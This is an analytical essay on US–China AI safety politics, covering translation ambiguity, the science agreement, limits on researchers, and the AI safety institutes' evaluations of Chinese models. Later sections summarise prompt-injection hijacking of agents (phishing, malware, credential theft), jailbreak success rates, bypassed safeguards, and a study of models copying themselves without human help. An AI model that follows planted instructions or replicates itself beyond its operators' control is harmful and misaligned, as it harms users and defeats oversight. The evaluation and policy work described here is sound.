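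Much of what the Chinese government says about AI is about opportunity. LeidenAsiaCentre (2025) quotes it calling the AI-driven digital revolution "a major historical opportunity" for national rejuvenation, a goal that covers wealth as well as strength. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy since 2017 has moved back and forth between control and growth, depending on how leaders judged the economy and the country's technological position. Trading off goals in this way is ordinary politics. If leaders treated AI as a constant emergency, we would expect them to maintain control even when growth was weak.

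According to *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng 2025), ChatGPT's success made Chinese leaders worry both about losing the competition with the United States and about ideological and regime security. They responded with rules on generative AI to preserve stability at home. A foreign chatbot that answers political questions freely threatens the Party in a way it does not threaten the American government, so Beijing would have reason to treat AI as a security matter even if the rivalry ended.

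### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. It appears in the words for seat belt and workplace safety, and in the names of the Ministry of State Security and the National Security Commission. Context usually makes the meaning clear, but it often doesn't in the phrase for "AI safety", because the same phrase is also the normal translation of "AI security".

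Suppose an American university proposes an "AI safety" project to a Chinese one, to test whether a model deceives its operators. In Chinese, the title could equally describe a project on censorship, network defense or state secrets. A cautious administrator in Beijing may send it to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the leading regulator of AI. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places that agency directly under the Party's propaganda department. If the Chinese paperwork is translated back into English as "AI security", an American compliance officer may ask whether the university is helping a foreign state control speech. Both officials have read the title correctly, but the engineers now have to answer questions about subjects they never meant to study.

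China Media Project argues, reasonably, that key parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A model that refuses to discuss a massacre meets Beijing's definition of safe output, but many people elsewhere would consider it dishonest.

The ambiguity is also useful. Both governments signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023, and each could interpret "safety" in its own way. Such an agreement causes problems later, when somebody has to decide what to test.

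Unofficial talks between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have tried to address differences in how the two sides define AI risks. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) describes a meeting in Munich in February 2025 where the two sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each gave its own definitions of nine of them. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part in the work, told China Daily that the aim was not just to agree on definitions: "It's about understanding why we define things differently."

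A simpler precaution is to name the specific failure instead of its general category. "Tests of whether a model copies itself to another computer without permission" means much the same thing in English and Chinese, and readers are less likely to mistake it for censorship. This wording would not reassure an official who objects to working with the partner.

### How Guo and Zhang map the documents

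Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that China, the United States and the European Union use the same words while governing different things. Their evidence is a semantic network analysis of official texts from 2023 to 2025, which maps the terms that appear near each other. Software links terms that appear together within a 15-term window more often than chance would predict. It also keeps some links between essential terms that don't meet this threshold.

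One of their measures, degree centrality, is the share of the other terms in the network that a term is linked to. The published scores imply networks of 50 terms. *Anquan* is the most connected term in the Chinese texts, with links to 14 of the other 49 terms (0.286). The most connected term in the American texts is "risk", with links to 19 of the other 49 (0.388).

They also measure how strongly two terms x and y attract each other:

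NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))] / −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. Normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI) is 0 if the terms appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 if neither appears without the other. For example, *quanyi* (rights and interests) appears in 75 windows of the Chinese texts, all of which also contain *anquan*. But *anquan* appears in about 37% of all windows, so the numerator is only log₂(1/0.37), or about 1.43. The denominator is about 6.37, because 75 windows are a small share of the total, which is roughly 6,200 based on the published scores. The result is a low score of 0.225, even though *quanyi* always appears with *anquan*.

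The terms that score highest with "safety" or *anquan* are the core of Guo and Zhang's argument:

| Texts | Closest term | Windows with that term | Of these, windows that also contain "safety" or *anquan* | NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | health | 975 | 715 | 0.517 |
| United States | robustness | 15 | 14 | 0.383 |
| China | stability | 135 | 128 | 0.242 |

They conclude that Europeans regulate AI as a product that must not injure anyone, Americans as a system that should work reliably, and the Chinese as part of the infrastructure that keeps society stable. They call the result *structural incommensurability*, meaning that shared vocabulary hides differences in what each governs, so technical adjustments alone cannot align the rules.

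The American result rests on very little evidence. If the window moves forward one term at a time, each occurrence of a word falls inside 15 successive windows, so a count of 15 means that "robustness" and "reliability", the second closest term, each occur only once in the American texts. A single sentence could have produced both scores. "Safety" occurs only 26 times and "security" 25 times. Biden's order alone uses "security" more often than that and is supposed to be part of the collection, so the software may have counted phrases such as "national security" separately or missed part of the text.

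*Anquan* is also less distinctive than Guo and Zhang suggest when they describe it as a "super-node" that connects technical terms to political ones. It has links to 14 of 49 terms in the Chinese network, and "safety" has links to the same number in both the American and European networks. Betweenness, a standard measure of whether a term bridges different parts of a network, is the share of shortest paths between other terms that run through it. *Anquan* scores 0.051 and the American "safety" 0.050, while the Chinese term for research and development scores 0.298.

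Some of the Chinese findings are better supported. *Anquan* occurs 196 times, more often than any other listed term except "artificial intelligence". The word for stability occurs at least nine times, nearly always close to *anquan*. Terms for generated content and for labels score highly on another measure of influence, which fits with Chinese regulators writing rules on labeling AI-generated content in those years. The texts support the view that Chinese officials connect *anquan* with social order, but they don't show that this is all the word means to them.

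### Whether the two governments regulate different things

If Guo and Zhang are right, a closer reading of the documents should find that Americans and Chinese mean different things even when they discuss the same risk. Siddiqui and colleagues read 430 passages from 44 documents, 30 of them Chinese, in the original languages and compared what the two countries had written about each type of risk. They found strong overlap on reliability and on transparency for users, moderate overlap on robustness, bias, explainability, dangerous capabilities and cybersecurity, and weak overlap only on privacy.

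The claim of incommensurability is hard to reconcile with how both countries use the term "reliability". The American standards agency NIST defines it as the ability to perform as required without failure. China's industry ministry and an associated think tank use the term in a similar way, and a Chinese standard requires specific tests for reliability, even though Guo and Zhang consider it typical of the American approach.

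Dangerous chemistry is a harder case. The Chinese think tank CAICT tests models on more than 20 items, including hazardous chemicals, which it originally filed under content security with gambling and pornography. Under Biden's order, the test was instead how much a model adds to what a person could already find on the internet. A model that repeats a textbook account of how a toxic gas forms could fail the Chinese test, because the content is forbidden, and pass the American one, because it adds nothing new. But a model should fail both tests if it gives an amateur a workable new route to a nerve agent.

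A passing grade in one country therefore can't substitute for a passing grade in the other. But engineers could score the same set of answers both ways and see where the results differ. Guo and Zhang say that no conversion rule exists. That is probably correct for the overall grade but much less convincing for individual answers, and they themselves assume that some translation is possible when they propose developing "mechanisms of translation."

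The overlap study has weaknesses that favor its conclusion. It sorted both countries' documents into categories from an American university's classification, which makes common ground easier to find. It used no formal measure of agreement between coders, and it relied on documents collected in April 2024, before Washington turned away from the language of safety. The documents also include company papers, which may have more in common than the two governments' positions do.

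Chinese categories have been changing as well. Siddiqui and colleagues report that a 2024 safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, and that a later draft dropped the passage. CAICT has since renamed the category that contained hazardous chemicals, and the new name refers to bottom lines and red lines. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review, drawing on a report by the research group Concordia AI, describes a shift in Chinese concern from what AI systems can say to what they can do. If that is right, the focus on content in Guo and Zhang's texts resulted partly from regulating chatbots, and it should weaken as companies release systems that act on their own.

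The two systems of regulation show signs of becoming somewhat more alike. Wu (2025) finds partial convergence on a fragmented approach in which local governments matter a great deal and technology companies act as co-regulators. CISS, the Tsinghua center where Xiao works, wrote in 2026 that the two countries were starting to agree on the importance of "AI safety and security", but it based this on statements by the heads of AI companies.

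Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that the remaining differences are political, because governments compete to define the main risk and whoever defines it gains an advantage. Dong says American talk of existential risk from the most advanced models makes Silicon Valley indispensable, while China's description of AI safety as a global public good challenges Western control of the subject. Dong's description of the American position was already out of date in September 2025, when the White House was talking about winning, not extinction. That change rather supports Dong's general point, since Washington changed its definition when its political interests changed.

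One of Guo and Zhang's conclusions does not follow from their evidence. They argue that if the governments regulate different objects, the realist premise of competition over a single asset is invalid. But their texts are mostly about civilian regulation, and two countries can have incompatible rules for chatbots while their armed forces want the same chips.

### Acceptance and exceptional measures

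Language alone doesn't meet the Copenhagen School's standard, which also requires an audience's acceptance and exceptional measures.

The strongest American candidate for securitization is an August 2023 order in which Biden restricted American investment in Chinese AI, advanced chips and quantum computing. He declared a national emergency to do so, and Americans lost a freedom to invest that they had taken for granted. Congress wrote similar restrictions into law in the annual defense act in December 2025. The securitizing actor, the audience and the measure are all easy to identify in this case.

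Even this case is ambiguous. Presidents have declared dozens of emergencies under the same statute, mostly to impose sanctions, and few Americans notice them. Once Congress has passed a law and a civilian department administers it under published rules, the restriction looks more like ordinary policy. The same is true of chip export controls, which began in 2020 and expanded four times under Biden, according to Siddiqui and colleagues.

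Within the United States, by contrast, describing AI as a matter of survival has led to few exceptional measures. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. But no government has taken over the laboratories, and companies need no federal license to train a model. The Genesis Mission also invokes the Manhattan Project, but it is mostly a plan to give scientists better computers and data. Washington has not securitized AI as a whole, though it has arguably securitized the flow of chips and money to China.

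China is harder to judge, because the test is whether leaders set aside normal procedure, and the Party can usually act without doing so. Its official concept of national security already covered eleven fields in 2014, including culture, ecology, and science and technology, and the list has grown since, so a security label on AI is weak evidence of how urgent officials think it is. Their conduct is better evidence. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration bargained over generative AI in a fairly ordinary way, even though the subject supposedly concerned the regime's survival. It published draft rules, received objections from companies and scholars, and softened the final version.

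It is equally hard to show that audiences accepted the security argument. The audiences Zeng identifies include local governments, many of which adopted their own AI plans. But they also stood to gain investment and favor with Beijing, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that they believed the argument. The silence of ordinary citizens and intellectuals is even weaker evidence, because they can't easily reject such an argument in public.

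Chinese officials may also have reasons to refuse cooperation that don't depend on securitization. Xiao writes that Western governments tend to think rules and transparency can build trust gradually, whereas China's diplomatic tradition treats trust more as a precondition for cooperation. If so, Beijing could turn down a formal joint project even if it regarded AI as a manageable risk.

A joint safety project is therefore open to different objections in Washington and Beijing. In Washington, the main objection is that the partner is Chinese. In Beijing, the objections are that the partner is American and that the subject falls under *anquan* (both "safety" and "security"), which the Party does not leave to engineers. More careful wording can reduce only the last objection.

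## The US–China science agreement and contact between researchers

For most of four decades, the US–China Science and Technology Agreement encouraged American and Chinese scientists to work together. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed it in January 1979, weeks after their countries established diplomatic relations. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024) describes it as part of an American strategy to counter the Soviet Union by building ties with China. This framework for technical cooperation therefore had a strategic purpose from the start, which probably helped it last.

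The agreement worked like Mitrany's scheme. It sets general terms but does not require anyone to do research. Agencies then sign narrower agreements for particular tasks, such as studying earthquakes. The Congressional Research Service estimates there are 30 agency-level protocols and 40 sub-agreements, in fields that include agriculture, health, nuclear safety and technical standards. A joint commission of science officials plans the work and is supposed to meet every year.

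*The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy of CSIS, a Washington think tank, credits the cooperation with a long study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal vaccine. But cooperation could fail even on diseases that threatened both countries. China reportedly once withheld influenza strains that the United States needed for its vaccines, and in 2019 it cut off access to American-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

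### Congress and the renewal

The agreement was due to expire on August 27, 2023. The two governments extended it for six months, then for six more, and let it lapse in August 2024 while they were still negotiating. On December 13 they signed a five-year renewal, backdated to the day of the lapse.

The agreement had lapsed before, in October 2017, and the first Trump administration revived it retroactively three months later, according to the USC US-China Institute's *Protocol Extending the Agreement* (2018). Opposition in Congress was more serious this time. Mike Gallagher, the Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, said in 2023 that an extension "would only further jeopardize our research and intellectual property", according to *Amid US-China rivalry, a landmark science deal faces new scrutiny*. His committee later concluded that federally funded research with Chinese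 partners had advanced China's military technology, including AI, The Washington Times (2024) reported. But more than a thousand scientists endorsed a letter by two Stanford physicists in favor of renewal (Jamir, 2024).

The House passed a bill that would have required human rights protections, limits on dual-use research and advance notice to Congress of any extension. The bill had not become law when the Biden administration signed the renewal, and the committee complained that the administration had ignored it. In the Copenhagen School's terms, the committee made a securitizing move that the House accepted as an audience but the administration did not. The move may still have had an effect, since Seligsohn and Kennedy suggest that the administration may have narrowed the agreement partly to blunt domestic opposition.

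### What the renewal covers

The renewal limits cooperation to basic research and will not help either country develop "critical and emerging technologies", according to the State Department's announcement, carried in The Peninsula's *US, China agree to extend Science and Technology Agreement for five years*. Basic research seeks general knowledge instead of a particular product. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that a State Department official gave earthquake sensor data as an example.

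The announcement did not name AI, but an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *US updates a science and technology pact with China*, did. The AP's reading is almost certainly right, because the White House's list of critical and emerging technologies, updated in February 2024, includes AI. The list's AI section also names technologies for improving AI safety, so the American government has explicitly put safety work in the sensitive category.

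The State Department published the agreement's text in April 2025. According to Seligsohn and Kennedy, the agreement covers only work between governments in the hard sciences, whereas earlier versions also covered universities and the social sciences. China IPR's *The Revised US-China Science and Technology Agreement* (2025), a legal blog post, adds that the new scope avoids sensitive technologies and that American agencies must clear projects within their own government first.

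*US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement* (McKenzie 2024) reported, before the text was public, that the renewal "explicitly excludes" work related to developing critical technologies. The State Department made a slightly weaker claim, that the agreement will not help anyone develop such technologies. That does not quite rule out studying how they fail.

Some AI safety research could therefore qualify on paper. For example, government laboratories in the two countries could study mathematically why two neural networks with the same training data behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, because that is basic research between governments and does not build a better model. Agreeing on how to measure reliability might fit under the existing cooperation on standards. A test of whether a leading model helps amateurs make weapons would not qualify, because it is applied work and needs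 the cooperation of the company that owns the model. Companies and universities do most AI safety research, and the science agreement no longer covers either.

An American and a Chinese university can still write a joint paper on AI safety, but they have lost an official endorsement that might have reassured a nervous compliance officer. Seligsohn and Kennedy consider it unclear whether the loss will make a difference.

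In *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, Simon and Wagner (2025) are more hopeful about the renewal, which they describe as a framework that now requires reciprocal access to laboratories and data. But in the passage on access that Seligsohn and Kennedy quote, each government promises only its "best efforts". The press also reported in April 2025 that the State Department would close the office responsible for such agreements.

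The governments have since handled AI separately from the science agreement. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to hold an AI dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists both and does not mention the science agreement.

### Rules that reach individual researchers

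Most researchers never deal with the agreement itself. They are more likely to deal with a visa officer or a university's research security office, and both usually look at where a person works or studied before looking at the project.

A 2020 presidential proclamation barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they had ties to institutions that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. The ban applies to students from these institutions whether they want to make AI systems safer or missiles more accurate. In 2025 the State Department threatened to "aggressively revoke" Chinese students' visas. A few months later, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students, which left applicants unsure which policy would apply.

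Simon and Wagner report that the number of new Chinese graduate students in sensitive technical fields fell by at least a third, from over 30,000 a year in the early 2010s to fewer than 20,000 by 2023. It is hard to say how much of this decline the proclamation caused, because the pandemic closed borders in the same year and Chinese universities had greatly improved.

The Pentagon keeps a list of foreign institutions it accuses of "problematic activities" and uses it in research funding decisions. In July 2026 it added Fudan University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The list now has 130 institutions, 88 of them Chinese, according to China Daily's *US urged to end research cooperation curbs* (2026). *Pentagon expands blacklist to include China's top civilian universities* (Frontado, 2026) describes the additions as extending the list beyond institutions with military links. The Pentagon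 then told 30 American universities to audit their ties to the listed institutions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon scrutinizes US university ties to China, Russia, Iran*.

Fudan's case shows how such a list affects safety research. In December 2024 a team there reported that two openly available models could copy themselves without human help, one of the failures safety researchers most want to detect. An American laboratory with Pentagon funding now has a strong reason not to repeat the experiment with the Fudan team. The list doesn't distinguish between that project and one on guiding drones, whereas an official following the decision rule described earlier would stop the drone project and might well approve the safety experiment.

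*Science in the crosshairs* (Peng, 2026) reports that in May Congress was discussing a ban on using federal research funds to collaborate with certain Chinese entities. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of American medical research, has already told grant recipients not to share their funding with any foreign partners. That rule also covers British and Japanese partners, so fear of Chinese gains does not explain it well.

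Sanctions have also affected journals and conferences. In May 2019 the Commerce Department restricted American exports to the Chinese company Huawei. The IEEE, an engineering society that publishes many computer science journals and runs conferences, responded by barring Huawei employees from reviewing or editing papers. Chinese academics protested, and the society lifted the ban within days, after the department clarified that the rules did not require it. No official had asked for the ban. The society's lawyers had read an export rule cautiously, the kind of routine decision that the Paris School studies.

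Chinese researchers face pressure from their own government and universities. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States. Officials feared that the travelers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might detain them as bargaining chips. Simon and Wagner write that some Chinese universities have quietly discouraged their staff from writing papers with Americans in sensitive fields. China's 2021 Data Security Law has made it harder for foreigners to work with Chinese data. Americans also have fears about travel, and the renewed agreement says that neither side should arbitrarily detain visiting scientists or stop them from leaving. Scientists from both countries can still meet elsewhere, as senior researchers have at the International Dialogues on AI Safety in Venice, but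 such meetings can't replace the four years a doctoral student spends in a laboratory.

### What happened to joint papers

American and Chinese scientists published about 55,000 joint papers in 2017 and about 45,000 in 2022, according to National Science Foundation figures that Simon and Wagner cite. A second database shows a similar fall of nearly 20% between 2017 and 2024.

These counts don't establish a cause, but comparisons with other countries rule out some explanations. Between 2017 and 2024, joint papers between the United States and the European Union rose by 21%, and those with India nearly doubled, so American scientists had not turned away from foreigners in general. Seligsohn and Kennedy note that although Chinese scientists had become less dependent on foreign partners, Chinese work with the European Union kept growing. Something specific to the American–Chinese relationship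 seems to have changed around 2018, when the Justice Department launched its China Initiative against economic espionage.

Ruixue Jia and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of security policy in a 2024 study of NIH investigations into undisclosed Chinese ties. They compared American scientists who had worked with Chinese partners with those who had worked with partners elsewhere. Once the investigations began, the first group became less productive than the second, especially when Jia and colleagues took the impact of the papers into account. This comparison is much better than a national count because both groups lived through the same pandemic and the same changes in American science. However, the study covers the life sciences, where laboratories depend on NIH money, while AI researchers can often get funding from companies instead.

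In AI, Simon and Wagner report a 54% fall over ten years in joint work on "advanced neural network applications". They interpret the pattern across fields as a deliberate retreat from strategically sensitive subjects. Some of their figures support this, such as a 42% rise in joint work on seismic imaging. But joint work on water treatment and on urban transport each fell by 46%, and neither subject is obviously sensitive. Simon and Wagner suggest that Chinese industrial policy influenced what Chinese researchers chose to study, which would be a separate cause from American security rules. AI researchers also change subjects quickly, so work in a category that was popular ten years ago may have declined everywhere.

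None of these studies measures AI safety research separately. A joint paper on making image classifiers harder to fool could be classified under neural network applications, computer security or neither. A researcher could count US–China papers on robustness, interpretability and similar subjects before and after 2018, and compare them with US–European papers on the same subjects. Without that comparison, the claim that security rules have reduced cooperation on AI safety is an inference from neighboring fields. It is reasonable because the rules make no exception for safety, but the size of the effect is unknown.

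### Theft, and what the restrictions prevent

The restrictions respond to a real problem. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, tried to obtain jet engine technology from GE Aviation. He arranged for one of its engineers to be invited to lecture at a university in Nanjing, and met the engineer there under a false name. An American jury convicted Xu in 2021. In January 2026 another jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI computing systems to benefit China. Security officials can also point to the exchanges between American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories in the 1990s, which ended amid allegations of spying.

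The Xu case is a good argument for vetting invitations and warning people before they travel, but a weaker one against joint papers. The Ding case is an even weaker argument against joint papers, because Ding took the files as an employee. The House committee, however, argues that open research with Chinese partners helps China's military even if everyone obeys the law. Some evidence suggests that China has gained more than the United States from official projects. In 2017 American patent officials identified over 400 Chinese patents that came from work under the science agreement and that China had commercialized without any benefit to American companies. Grieco's theory predicts this kind of complaint about unequal gains.

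Critics of the restrictions have a strong case against how the government enforced them. The China Initiative investigated many academics for errors in grant paperwork. The Justice Department ended it in 2022, after several failed prosecutions and complaints of racial profiling. Simon and Wagner also argue that the United States knows less and less about what Chinese laboratories can do, while Chinese scientists still read American papers. Their publisher, the Quincy Institute, favors a less confrontational foreign policy, but the point holds for any research intended for publication. They are less convincing when they infer from China's continued rise that it gained little from American partners, because nobody knows how fast China would have risen with more of them.

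A ban on joint authorship of AI safety papers protects very little, because Chinese researchers can read a published method for detecting deception in models whether or not a Chinese scientist helped to write it. Working together for months, however, also teaches each side things that are never published, such as which approaches failed and how the other laboratory runs its largest experiments. Security officials have better grounds for restricting that kind of contact, but it is also how scientists learn whether to trust each other's results.

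## The AI safety institutes and their turn to national security

Government specialists could in principle do some of the joint safety work that universities and companies now find difficult. Since 2023, several governments have set up technical institutes to test advanced AI, and these are the closest thing in the field to the agencies Mitrany had in mind. They have a narrow task, employ researchers instead of diplomats, and can't fine or license anyone.

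Britain launched the first AI safety institute at the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United States announced its own the same week. The American institute became part of the standards agency NIST. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the American institute test their models before release, and in November the two institutes published the results of a joint test of one of Anthropic's models.

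### A network without China

The same month, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) began work in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. In its mission statement, the network promised "a new phase of international cooperation on AI safety".

A year later the members dropped "safety" from the group's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that the group would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. The network has since published a list of agreed practices and open questions in testing and continued that work at a meeting in Seoul, according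 to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

China signed the Bletchley Declaration but was not a founding member of the network, and UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) still did not list it as a member. China may have been absent in 2024 simply because it had no such institute. It launched a rough equivalent three months later.

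Mitrany's rule is that the task should determine the members. Chinese companies make some of the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, while Kenya makes no leading models. Including Kenya is reasonable, since Kenyans use these systems too, but that doesn't justify leaving out China. The members seem to have chosen one another based partly on political trust.

### Old and new mandates

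Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. It would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would run a new criminal misuse team jointly with the interior ministry. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said its work wouldn't change.

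The referent object did change. In 2023 the institute's stated mission was to minimize surprise "to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The 2025 announcement was mostly about protecting British citizens and national security. Working with a Chinese laboratory fits the first mission more easily than the second.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but the mandate he gave the center is largely about national security. A week earlier, he had still described the job in terms of safety, asking "Is this a safe model?" and promising not to regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

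The center's current mandate is on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page. The best comparison is with President Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024, which set the old institute's testing tasks, and with its role in the network:

| Subject | In late 2024 | Since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Main government contact for voluntary testing | The same |
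| Dangers named | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, models that act maliciously on their own or automate the building of other dangerous models | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons |
| Foreign models | No special task | Capabilities, adoption, security flaws and hidden behavior of adversaries' systems |
| Work abroad | Cooperation on the science of AI safety | Resisting "burdensome" foreign regulation, ensuring American "dominance" of standards |

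The turn to national security began under Biden. His memorandum made weapons and hacking the core of the testing program, and in November 2024 the institute set up a task force with the defense, energy and homeland security departments. Lutnick kept that focus and added competition with China.

He also narrowed the list of dangers. The new mandate names three dangers only as examples, so it doesn't forbid tests of whether a model might escape its operators' control. But it mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only in connection with adversaries' systems, although an American model could also deceive its operators.

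The center has since changed its name again, from CAISI to CAISSI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced on September 29 that Trump had ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that agencies have applied the order unevenly. The tasks NIST now lists for the center are nearly word for word those ETCentric listed in 2025, so the new name is weak evidence of any change in the center's work.

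### American tests of Chinese models

Trump's AI plan of July 2025 directed the center to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, and the center started with DeepSeek's. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, released that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks.

The most useful results concerned security. Attackers can plant instructions in the emails or web pages that an AI agent reads. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on leading American models. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. When the center used a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied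 with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These safety findings are as relevant to DeepSeek users in China as to those in the United States. But the center published them alongside findings that DeepSeek cost more to use than a comparable American model and repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Lutnick called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The center had tested no foreign models except DeepSeek's, so its results could not support a warning about models from other countries.

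The release also described DeepSeek's weakness at hacking tasks as a shortcoming. It is one for a customer who wants help securing a network, but the same weakness reduces the risk of misuse. By 2026, the center's main concern about Chinese models was that they were getting better at hacking.

The 2026 reports are more sober. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) contains no statement from a politician and reports that the model was cheaper than its closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. It also explains how the center compares models. The method comes from educational testing and treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability

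p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

so it has an even chance when the difficulty matches its ability. The center then puts ability on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. The gap of 460 points means that GPT-5.5 has about 14 times better odds on any given task. If DeepSeek V4 solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

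The center concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own figures implied about two. Much of the difference comes from tests that DeepSeek did not report, some of them private. DeepSeek V4 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on one mathematics exam, 97% to 92%, but lost to it, 44% to 60%, on a programming test that the center built and kept private. The center committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it didn't pick them to make DeepSeek look bad. But Chinese engineers can't check the most important result, because the center keeps some tests private.

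NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also reports mixed results. The Chinese model blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models, and it would help develop cyberattacks. But it seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models. CAISI added, however, that people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards.

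In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a new Chinese model from the company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported how well the model could exploit 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, whereas the best models did so with an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes noted that the simulated network had no active defenders and that there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

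Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came out in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues published their own tests with Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, in which simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Japan's institute also tested GLM-5.3 and found it more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026). So institutes in three member countries have tested Chinese models for the same danger, but the network has no Chinese member to compare results with.

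### Can the same body be a partner?

Testing a rival's products doesn't have to be hostile. American aviation officials examine European airliners before letting them into service, and work closely with their European counterparts. The manufacturer takes part and learns what it has to fix.

American AI companies have that kind of relationship with the center. In September 2025 OpenAI described how the center had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which uses websites on a person's behalf. Attackers who combined the flaws with a hijacking technique could take over a session about half the time. The center told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day. The DeepSeek evaluation, published the same month, concerned the same type of attack, but the center presented it to the public as a reason to avoid DeepSeek's product.

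The center could send Chinese developers its security findings before it publishes them. This would protect Americans who use Chinese models and reveal little about American technology. But it would also remove a reason to buy American models, and the center's job includes supporting American leadership in AI, so an official who sees AI mainly as a competition may regard a safer DeepSeek as a loss for the United States.

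The center also develops tests with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, so a Chinese company that gave it special access would reasonably expect those agencies to learn about its models. A Chinese engineer might hesitate to draft a common standard with an organization that aims for American dominance of standards, and the Americans would worry about giving away elicitation methods.

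One-way exchange is easier. The browser test used on Kimi K3 is public, so Moonshot's engineers can run it themselves. In November 2026 the center also asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it (NIST, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). The joint biological weapons test imagined earlier would mainly measure uplift. Chinese specialists can use the draft's methods without anyone's permission, but they would not help interpret the American results.

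### China's counterparts

China presented its counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), alongside the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. The American institute did not take part in the summit. CnAISDA is a coalition of existing organizations centered on Tsinghua University. Its Chinese name includes the words for "research network" and puts "development" before *anquan*, which means both safety and security.

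Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews to describe the China AI Safety and Development Association. They found that its main function was to represent China in international discussions, and that it did not seem set up to test models itself. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Several of them seem to be worried about catastrophic risks, but the government probably supports the association more because it wants a voice abroad. The government's exact relationship to the association is unclear.

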